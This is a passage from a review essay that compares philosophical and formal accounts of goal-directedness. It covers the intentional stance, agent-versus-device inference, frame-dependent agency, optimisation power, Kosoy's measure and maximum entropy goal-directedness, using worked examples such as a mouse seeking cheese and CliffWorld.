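The *Comment* accepts that the argument is sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She defends a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which is a weaker and more plausible claim than logical entailment.

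The argument works if we assume that the man's utility depends only on which drink he ends up with and how much money he has, because each trip round the circle is then a plain loss. This assumption may often hold for AI systems, because developers tend to grade them on results, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of utility. It is also too strict for people, who often care how a result came about. For example, most chess players would rather lose than win by cheating.

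### Goals and beliefs for every system

The function *U* gives a system a goal but no beliefs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, work with both, which is closer to Dennett. They imagine a theorist who knows how likely a system is to produce each output after any sequence of inputs. The theorist invents an environment to represent what the system believes about its surroundings, and adds a success signal, which the system can't observe, to represent what it wants. The theorist may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if its behaviour gives the highest possible chance of at least one success in the invented environment. The real environment plays no part in this test, so a system can count as perfectly rational even if its real environment differs from the invented one.

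McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution. Some are trivial; for example, if success is impossible in the invented environment, everything the system does is optimal.

They therefore ask which systems have an attribution of beliefs and a goal that is enough, by itself, to predict exactly what the system would do. All deterministic systems have one, and no other systems do. For any deterministic system, the theorist can invent a world in which even one departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible.

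The mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 shows why this fails when behaviour is random. If one direction gave a better chance of success, a mouse that always went that way would do better. So the 0.8 mouse can be optimal only if both directions are equally good. But then a mouse that tosses a coin is optimal too, so no combination of beliefs and goal makes 0.8 the only optimal probability.

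If an attribution fits the system now, even a contrived one, an updated version will fit at the next step, after the system has acted and taken in new information. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, except that the theorist must also assume that the system hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has.

For example, suppose that after one step there is a 90% chance that the system has succeeded and is now in environment X, and a 10% chance that it has failed and is in environment Y. The system can't tell which. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. Since only one success counts, the system should choose B. It therefore acts as though it were sure of being in Y, even though it is probably in X.

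### What the theorem leaves open

McGregor and colleagues call their result a "no-go theorem" in a sense. Every system behaves optimally for some goal, so optimality alone can't distinguish agents from other systems. Requiring a unique fit between behaviour and goal doesn't help, because it groups a deterministic stone with a deterministic chess program and excludes a mouse that sometimes wavers. In the more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, they say their work calls into question whether anyone can in principle tell agents from non-agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

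This is right about tests that check only whether a goal fits, but it doesn't apply to tests that compare how well different goals, or a goal and a mechanism, explain behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank attributions, and ranking is central to Dennett's view. Supposing that a system believes all will be lost if it does anything else would hardly ever help to explain what it does.

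The theorem also doesn't cover how a system represents its beliefs. The belief that a jar holds seven biscuits and the belief that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49 are true in exactly the same cases, but a person can hold one without having thought of the other.

The link between determinism and unique fit can also fail to hold when a system has limits. In a simple version of an example from game theory, a driver with no memory passes two identical exits and wants the second. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability *p* at each exit, he takes the right one with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at ¼ when *p* = ½. Tossing a coin is uniquely best among strategies without memory, so here a goal does single out random behaviour. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits will help explain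 why some attributions are better than others, but they have only begun to study them.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour and ranks them by simplicity. A device explanation gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly does whatever serves that goal best.

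*M*<sub>d</sub> is the probability of the observed outputs, averaged over many possible rules, with each rule weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. *M*<sub>g</sub> is the corresponding average over possible goals. If an observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>d</sub> + *M*<sub>g</sub>).

In the most general version, a rule or goal that takes ℓ bits to write down gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. A trivial utility function of the form "do exactly this, then this, then this" takes about as many bits as the behaviour itself, so it gets almost no weight and explains no more than a list of the actions would.

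A stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws predict its parabolic path directly and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain that path. A thermostat is borderline, because "switch the heating on when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses moves without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the current position. It still counts as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than its mechanical description, which is a huge list of numbers.

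Whether the stone counts as goal-directed depends on which goals the observer considers. The extremal principles that Suppes mentioned provide a goal that works better than "reach the ground". If an observer assumes that the stone's goal is to minimise the relevant quantity along its path, given where and when it starts and lands, they can derive the parabola too. For that observer, the stone is about as borderline a case as the thermostat.

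### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They steered a yellow triangle around the grid and calculated whether its path looked more like the work of a device or an agent. A device's moves could depend only on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move, which gives 24 possible situations and more than a hundred trillion possible deterministic rules. An agent had only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and sometimes made mistakes.

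The costs in the table are the negative natural logarithms of *M*<sub>d</sub> and *M*<sub>g</sub>, so a lower cost means a better explanation. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the costs differed by 6.85. The odds in favour of an agent were therefore *e*<sup>6.85</sup>, or about 944 to 1.

| Path of the triangle | Device cost | Agent cost | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
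| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 in a billion |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 1 in 10 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon (36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost exactly 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

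The published figures for the wall-following path don't quite agree with one another, but the device explanation wins easily on any of them.

An agent that takes a slow, clumsy route to the blue balloon can still be recognised as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach by following simple rules. This is a good result for the method.

The result for the random path is less reassuring. Guessing uniformly among the four directions would have given a loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either explanation did. The method cannot return "neither", so the 92% probability of a device means only that the device explanation was slightly less bad than the other.

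### How the answer depends on the observer

For the path that changes direction, the result depends heavily on which kinds of agent the observer is prepared to consider, even though the triangle's moves are the same. The figure of 30.30 is for agents that can switch goals along the way. For agents that keep one goal throughout, the figure is 92.14, and the odds shift to about a trillion to one in favour of a device.

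The wall-follower raises a similar problem. Orseau and colleagues note that someone might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but their calculation doesn't include that goal, because all four goals on the list are balloons. Adding wall avoidance to the list would presumably lower the agent cost, though we can't say by how much without redoing the calculation.

The starting odds matter too, though less. Suppose an observer thinks that only one moving triangle in a thousand is an agent. After seeing one go straight to the magenta balloon, she would put the probability that it is an agent at just under one half instead of 0.999. Disagreement caused by different starting odds usually shrinks as the path gets longer, but however long she watches, she will not infer a goal that she left off her list.

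The general version, with its weights of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, has a deeper problem with what counts as a rule. If devices can be any computer program, then one of them is an interpreter that takes a goal and works out the best actions. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device whose description is longer only by the fixed length of the interpreter. If the interpreter took 10 bits, the probability that a system is an agent could never exceed 1/(1 + 2<sup>−10</sup>), or about 0.999, however long anyone watched it. A real interpreter would take many more bits, which would move the limit closer to 1 but not remove it.

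Observers can avoid this by also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Almost everything may then look like an agent instead, because time spent planning is penalised in device explanations but not in agent explanations. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. This is reasonable, but it is hard to see it as a discovery about which systems have goals.

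These probabilities also don't measure how goal-directed a system is. If each step favours the agent explanation by a factor of 1.1, the odds are about 2.6 to 1 after ten steps and nearly 14,000 to 1 after a hundred, even though the system hasn't become any more goal-directed. So the clustering of probabilities near 0 and 1 in the table isn't evidence of a sharp boundary between agents and devices. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is meant to measure the strength of goal-directedness directly, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it too depends on the observer's choices.

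### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on the observer. They start from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system has any one of these features requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. A reference frame is a set of four such choices, one for each feature.

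The boundary between agent and environment is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. Someone studying a learning program can likewise count its whole neural network as the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. The choice can change which policy is optimal. A critic could reply that these are different systems, so their different properties aren't surprising. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

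The idea that an agent is the source of its actions is meant to distinguish a bird flapping its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Kenton and colleagues developed a way to find agents in a causal model, a diagram of what affects what, and they noted that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. In some cases, one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another equally plausible set doesn't.

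For goals, Abel and colleagues rely on the vacuity problem, which is that any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which of these goals are meaningful.

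Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A policy that always responds to the same input with the same action is adaptive if a change in output is enough, since different inputs can produce different actions, but not if the rule itself has to change. A thermostat adapts in the weaker sense, but it adapts in the stronger sense only if somebody turns the dial.

### Does relative mean arbitrary?

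Abel and colleagues describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary, but for adaptation and the source of an action, they claim only that some systems look different from two frames. This doesn't make the two frames equally good. Anyone can adopt a frame in which a rock tries to convince people that it is a rock, but it doesn't help us predict anything new about the rock. They also leave open how to choose a frame and mention predictive or explanatory power, in the spirit of Dennett, as one possible principle, and if that principle works, the choice isn't arbitrary.

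The comparison with physics helps up to a point. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Neither figure is arbitrary, because anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other, and observers on the train and the platform agree on events, such as whether her coffee has spilled. Frames for agency have no such conversion rules yet. Abel and colleagues say that they haven't defined a frame mathematically or formally proved their claim.

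Dennett gives a more useful example of how much freedom an observer has. Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but must work much harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and neither can show that the other's pattern is an illusion.

Dennett thinks the same thing can happen when two people interpret a third. They may disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, and each may be right on some occasions. There may be no deeper fact that settles whose account of her desires is true. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett's claim is stronger, because Jones and Brown sometimes make different bets.

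But an observer who bets on a pattern that isn't there will lose money. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling astrology, but nobody has by betting on it. So the observer chooses which description to use and how many errors to tolerate, but not how well the description predicts.

Describing a system by its goal helps more with some systems than with others. An observer can describe a thermostat mechanically or by its goal with about equal ease. With the Go network, she could do without the goal only if she could work through its enormous list of numbers in her head. The advantage of the goal-based description could fall anywhere between these two cases, and neither Dennett's criterion nor the formula of Orseau and colleagues implies that intermediate values are rare.

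## How can the strength of goal-directed behaviour be measured?

Several researchers have tried to quantify how goal-directed a system is. Some of their measures depend on how special the result is, and others on how well the goal predicts the choices that led to that result.

### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, proposed a simple measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The system's optimisation power, in bits, is

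OP = −log<sub>2</sub>(share of outcomes at least as good).

If only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes gives 2 bits, since two of the eight are at least that good. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

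The calculation needs two inputs, a preference ordering over the outcomes and a way of weighting them, and neither is easy to get. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. If we assume a mind wanted exactly that string, the result counts as 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky therefore adds a condition: stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of what happens. A coin that always lands heads fails this condition, because "it always lands heads" is as short as "it wants to land heads". Orseau and colleagues later turned a similar comparison into a calculation.

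An observer with a finite list of outcomes can weight them equally by counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, instead uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. A result then scores two bits if the default had a one in four chance of doing at least as well. The score depends heavily on this default. One reader of the review noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default is basically the whole problem.

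The same reader imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first shows vastly more optimisation power, though it is no harder than pressing the second. Yudkowsky would probably accept this. He answered a related point about his own post by saying that measuring effort was a different task.

A more damaging objection to using optimisation power as evidence that a system has a goal is that it leaves out how likely the result would be if the system were pursuing that goal. A result worth 10 bits has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by luck. But if we know that any optimiser in the area would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimiser was at work.

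The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The review tried to include utilities, but one version depended on the utility of the worst outcome listed, even if that outcome could never happen. In another version, doubling every utility doubled the number of bits, although this leaves the preferences unchanged.

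### Charging for complicated goals

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, deals with contrived goals by subtracting their cost. Her measure of goal-directed intelligence, *g*, compares a system with the cheapest program that could do its job. For a given goal and given beliefs,

*g* = *C*(program) − *C*(goal) − *C*(beliefs).

*C*(program) is the lowest value of *C* for any program that would achieve the goal at least as well as the system does if the beliefs were true. *C*(goal) is the value of *C* for a statement of the goal, and *C*(beliefs) is a penalty for how far the beliefs depart from a very general starting point. The system's score is the highest *g* it gets from any combination of goal and beliefs.

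Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning at Go takes 200 units to describe, the rules of the game take 300, and the simplest program that can play as well as our Go player takes 10,000. Then *g* is 10,000 − 200 − 300 = 9,500. If we replace "win" with "make exactly the moves this player makes", the goal takes about as many units to describe as the program, so *g* is close to zero.

A program's complexity here includes its length, the time and memory it needs to run, and the time and memory needed to set it up. Length alone may not be enough, because a short interpreter could work out the best actions from the goal, as in the comparison of agents and devices. Kosoy counts the logarithm of running time, so searching through 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities adds about as much complexity as storing an *n*-bit answer. She later concluded that a version based only on length can also work, because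 some beliefs are so broad that no program can calculate the best response to them.

With the goal and beliefs fixed, *g* is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes, with simpler programs weighted as more probable. It depends only on the policy, so the chess program that searches ahead and the one that looks up the same moves in a table get the same score. Calculating *g* is difficult because it requires showing that no simpler program does as well, which is infeasible for anything as complicated as a mouse.

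### How MEG scores the mouse

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is much easier to calculate, at least in small worlds. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. Researchers first model how a system would behave if it pursued a certain goal with a certain level of skill and had no other tendencies. The score is how much better this model predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

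The mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.6, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Other policies have the same expected utility. For example, a lopsided policy could find the cheese every time it is on the left and 60% of the time it is on the right. Among all policies with a given expected utility, MEG uses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable one. The lopsided policy has an entropy of 0.34, because its behaviour on the left is predictable. Going towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on both sides has an entropy of 0.50, the highest available. Using the highest-entropy policy avoids building in a preference for left or right that the goal doesn't require.

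MEG repeats this for every expected utility that some policy could attain, from −1 to 1, so that clumsy systems can count as goal-directed too. For a single decision, all the resulting policies have the form

P(*d*) = *e*<sup>β*u*(*d*)</sup> / Σ *e*<sup>β*u*(*d*′)</sup>,

where *u*(*d*) is the expected utility of option *d* and the sum covers all the options. The number β is the rationality parameter. For the mouse, the probability of going towards the cheese is *e*<sup>β</sup> / (*e*<sup>β</sup> + *e*<sup>−β</sup>). When β = 0 it tosses a coin, and as β grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes. When β = ln 2, the probability is 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8, which matches our mouse.

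It remains to score the predictions. A prediction earns the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, averaged over the mouse's behaviour:

- the model with β = ln 2 earns 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50;
- a uniform guess earns ln ½ = −0.69.

The difference is 0.19, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. (A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit, and equals about 1.44 bits.) A mouse that always reaches the cheese gets 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. In general,

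MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max E<sub>π</sub>[Σ (log π<sup>maxent</sup>(*D*) − log(1/*n*<sub>*D*</sub>))],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, *n*<sub>*D*</sub> is the number of options at each decision, and the maximum is over the maximum entropy policies for the utility function *U*.

When a system makes a series of decisions, the value of each action depends partly on what an equally imperfect system would do afterwards. The algorithm starts with some β and compares the utility the model predicts with the utility the real system gets. It raises β if the real system does better, and stops when the two utilities are equal.

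### What the score rewards

Doubling every utility or adding five to each leaves MEG unchanged. Doubling has no effect because MEG searches for the best β, which halves when the utilities double. If β were fixed at 1, the predictions for the perfect mouse would score −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, even though the mouse behaved the same way in both cases.

The score can't fall below zero because the models always include the uniform policy, so the best model predicts at least as well as guessing. The maximum score is the sum of log *n*<sub>*D*</sub> over all decisions. A system reaches it if the goal has only one best policy and the system follows that policy. The falling stone has one option, and log 1 = 0, so it scores zero for every goal. A thermostat has two options, only one of which is right in any given circumstances, and it gets the maximum for its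 small problem by always choosing the right one.

A system also scores zero for anything it can't affect. If the mouse's choices don't influence the weather, every policy does equally well at producing sunshine. The maximum entropy policy is then the uniform one, which has no advantage over guessing.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always reaches it. MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance was an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely to happen by chance as always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than random. This seems worth doing if the question is what a system's goal is, since a mouse that flees the cheese has a goal other than reaching it.

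An observer who doesn't know the goal can calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. If the class includes utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because any behaviour maximises some utility function of that kind. MEG avoids this by letting the observer define utility over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, whereas Kosoy subtracts the complexity of the goal from the score.

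### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Each step in the goal square earns +10, each step on a cliff square −10, and each step anywhere else −1. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes the agent up one square.

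In one experiment, an agent followed the best policy but acted at random on a fraction of its moves, which was set at values from 0.1 to 0.9. As that fraction rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent's goal-directedness score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and at 0.7 and above it was below 0.01. When the algorithm instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, using a small neural network to represent the candidates, the score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1.

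These results are what one would hope for, but the first drop is surprisingly large. A fully optimal agent scored 37.8 for the true reward in the other experiment, so making 10% of actions random seems to remove most of the score. The likely explanation is that MEG models an imperfect agent as making most of its mistakes where they reduce the reward only slightly. Random actions are just as common beside the cliff as elsewhere, so an agent that nearly always acts well can still earn a low total reward. A model that matches this low total predicts many bad choices that the agent doesn't make. If so, the score depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as their number.

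The other experiment varied the difficulty of the task. The goal region covered one, two, three or four squares along each edge from the corner, and the agent always followed an optimal policy.

| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

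Making the goal easier lowered the score for the true reward overall, though the score rose slightly at the last step. An easier goal counts for less because success gives little evidence that a system was trying if almost any policy would have succeeded. In a four-armed maze where one arm holds cheese and a mouse always goes there, the mouse's MEG is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If two arms hold cheese, a model of a cheese-seeker gives each a probability of ½, since either would satisfy the goal, and the score falls to ln 2, or 0.69. With cheese in three arms the score is 0.29, and with cheese in all four it is zero. These are also the values of Yudkowsky's optimisation power, converted from bits to nats.

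The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high because the optimal agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards those squares. Similarly, a mouse in the maze that always picks the nearer of two cheeses would score 1.39 for the goal of reaching the nearer cheese's arm.

In the first row of the table, the best-fitting utility function had a lower average score than the true reward, though it should score at least about as well. The neural network can find a good utility function and miss a better one, so MacDermott and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on goal-directedness.

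### Goals that pay off rarely

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from three ways of producing policies. The first is to pick a policy at random. The second is to pick a random reward function and then find a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. The third is the same as the second, except that the reward function is sparse, meaning that only some states or moves earn more than almost nothing. Sparse rewards are meant to produce far-sighted policies. A mouse in a maze with crumbs at every junction can do well by looking one step ahead, but if the only food is a piece of cheese at the far end, the mouse has to choose turns that lead to food much later.

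The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a ratio, such as

*G*(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | random policy).

A policy that is four times as likely to come from solving a sparse problem as from random choice has *G* = 4. These probabilities are hard to calculate for a large system, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy came from solving a sparse problem, then *G* = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

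The researchers generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and gave every state at least one action that stays put. They computed near-optimal policies for half of the environments and assigned random policies to the rest. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy stayed put, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies with high scores stayed put less and could reach more states.

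This makes sense, because a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, and an agent heading for a distant reward rarely has reason to. But it also means that the classifier partly detects movement, so the superintelligent bottle cap from the discussion of Filan's example, whose only goal is to stay on its bottle, might get a low score.

Xu and Rivera also applied a classifier to the internal activity of a language model, and it could tell whether the model had been trained on a few words per passage or on every word. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a second classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to identify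 it. This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute Xu and Rivera, who used activity instead of raw weights and weren't trying to tell one goal from another.

### Missing cheese and a second mouse

Most of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern MEG. In their first case, a mouse wanders around a grid with no cheese. Since every policy does equally well at getting the cheese, wandering at random is optimal, and they conclude that under the definition any agent can count as directed towards anything it cannot influence. They concede in a footnote that MEG gives this mouse a score of zero. They reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, but this is true only in the sense that they all score zero.

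The case reveals a different problem, which is that a mouse searching every corner for cheese that isn't there also scores zero, even though it wants cheese as much as any mouse could. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole raises the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not a lack of goal-directedness. An experimenter could put the mouse in a grid with cheese and measure again, but the score applies only to the situations measured.

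In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model it. If the only outcome is falling in, every policy has the same expected utility and the score is zero, even if the diagram includes an arrow from the mouse's movement to its fate. If the model also records the route, the mouse could score above zero for "falling in from the left". The two scores don't conflict, because they are measured against different outcomes.

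The objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. If wanting cheese and wanting to end one's hunger predict the same behaviour, MEG gives them the same score. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their measure is "highly dependent" on which variables the observer chooses. The lopsided mouse, for example, scores 0.19 if the only variable is whether it gets the cheese. If the observer also records which side the cheese was on, a utility function can give cheese on the left a much higher value, and the score approaches 0.36.

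Picking the goal with the highest score doesn't solve the problem either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the later one. They see this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a plan for next week by looking at tomorrow's outcomes. But if the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through eating the cheese, eating will always score at least as high as ending hunger, so MEG can't show that the mouse eats in order to stop being hungry.

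In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice race for the same cheese. If one runs the wrong way, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's policy, and they argue that this circularity makes the calculation infeasible in practice. But an observer can measure one mouse's goal-directedness without solving the whole game, by treating the other mouse's actual policy as part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld. If the mice respond only to each other's earlier moves, there is also no causal loop.

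This answer leaves out a rival's reactions. MEG compares the mouse's behaviour with what the mouse would have done at other levels of skill, but a real rival might have changed its behaviour in response. The score therefore describes a mouse facing one fixed opponent. This could be seriously misleading for people and companies that constantly adjust to one another, and the MEG paper doesn't address it. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather run realistic simulations with many agents and study features such as persistence directly.

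### Where would a threshold go?

MEG rises smoothly as the mouse gets better at finding the cheese. It is 0.02 nats when the mouse goes the right way with probability 0.6, 0.08 at 0.7, 0.19 at 0.8 and 0.37 at 0.9. Zero and the maximum are both natural places to draw a line. A line at zero would include a mouse that goes the right way with probability 0.501, which scores about two millionths of a nat. A line at the maximum would include a good thermostat but exclude every human being.

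We also can't rank systems by their scores, because the maximum score depends on how many decisions a system makes and how many options it has. Dividing each score by its maximum puts all systems on a scale from 0 to 1, but then the mouse gets 0.28 and the thermostat gets 1.

A small change in policy can sometimes cause a large change in MEG. Suppose two mice in a maze behave identically except at the first fork, where one turns into an area full of cheese and the other into an area with none. The first mouse has many chances to show what it is after, and the second has hardly any. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of two nearly identical policies can differ by any amount for this reason. This difference comes from where the mice spend their time, so it wouldn't mark a boundary between kinds of agent.

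Kosoy's measure defines one sharply separate class, the perfectly goal-directed systems, for which *g* is infinite. In the version that penalises the use of time and memory, this means that no finite program can do as well. But every finite machine's own program does as well as the machine and has a finite penalty, so no machine anyone could build belongs to the class. With Xu and Rivera's ratio, *G* = 1 is a natural dividing line, but its position depends on which two methods of producing policies the observer compares.

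Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents in causal models gives a yes-or-no answer, and MacDermott and colleagues object to it partly for that reason. They also show that the answer can depend on labelling. A model of the mouse contains an agent when some variables are labelled as mechanisms, but essentially the same model without the labels doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues made their own measure, MEG, continuous because they think agency is a matter of degree, so its lack of a threshold can't be evidence for that view. There can still be a sharp change at some point on a continuous scale, as when water boils at 100 degrees.

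## Must a goal-directed system contain its goal, or a model of the world?

MEG and Kosoy's measure both depend only on a system's policy, not on how the system works inside. Many philosophers and AI researchers think this leaves something out, but they disagree about what, and in particular about whether a goal-directed system must contain a representation of its goal, a model of its surroundings, both or neither.

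### Reasons that cause actions

On the standard theory of action, which grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s, an agent needs mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, on this theory, a movement is an intentional action if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way and make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. The woman going to the dentist turns because she wants to keep her appointment and believes that the side street leads there.

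Davidson had good grounds for insisting on causes. Suppose the woman also likes the smell of a bakery on the side street. Both reasons fit her turning, but perhaps she turned only because of the appointment. Davidson held that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. We still have to find out which reason that was. Psychologists try to do this with animals by making a food unpleasant and seeing whether the animal keeps working for it.

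The phrase "in the right way" is the hardest part to define. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to rid himself of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, yet he hasn't let go intentionally. A natural fix is to require that the intention keep guiding the movement after it starts, so that the climber could have tightened his grip again. But that reintroduces something close to the feedback of Rosenblueth and colleagues, except that a mental state now sets the target.

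Which test cases pass depends on what it takes to have a belief. Davidson thought it took language, which excludes the mouse. Others credit animals with beliefs and desires when that best explains what they do. But the philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behavior as well as a desire can. On Dennett's view even a chess program could have beliefs, but most defenders of the standard theory require inner states with the right content.

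### The spider and the boy

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking across the floor with one whose legs a boy moves in the same pattern with strings. Only the first spider guides its legs. This looks like the difference between a man raising his arm and somebody else lifting it, but hardly anyone would say that the spider has intentions or reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore lists the spider's kind of goal-directed activity as a separate level of action, below intentional action.

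Frankfurt thought that the standard theory wrongly focuses on what came before a movement instead of what happens during it. A driver coasting downhill may be doing nothing because he is happy with his speed and direction. He is still in control of the car, because he would brake or steer if something went wrong.

So far this resembles the accounts based on disturbance, but Frankfurt added that the guidance has to come from the whole creature. A person's pupils widen when the light fades and narrow again if it returns, but a mechanism in her eyes guides these changes, rather than the person herself. This distinction is clear enough for people but harder to apply to a spider, since we would need to know what a spider's guidance involves beyond the mechanisms in its legs and nervous system.

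Defenders of the standard theory can accept the spider example by treating their theory as an account of intentional agency only. This seems right, but it means conceding that something can pursue a goal without beliefs and desires. Some philosophers also doubt that people need mental representations for skilled activities such as driving or improvising jazz. Defenders reply that the theory never required conscious deliberation, and that a musician improvises while carrying out longer plans, such as playing a concert. The case for representation is much stronger for those longer plans, because it is hard to see how someone could save for retirement without somehow representing their own old age.

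### Goals of one's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) define agency without mental states, using conditions that a single cell might satisfy. Abel and colleagues started from this definition. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, list its conditions as individuality (marking itself off from its surroundings), interactional asymmetry (being the source of its own activity) and normativity (setting its own norms).

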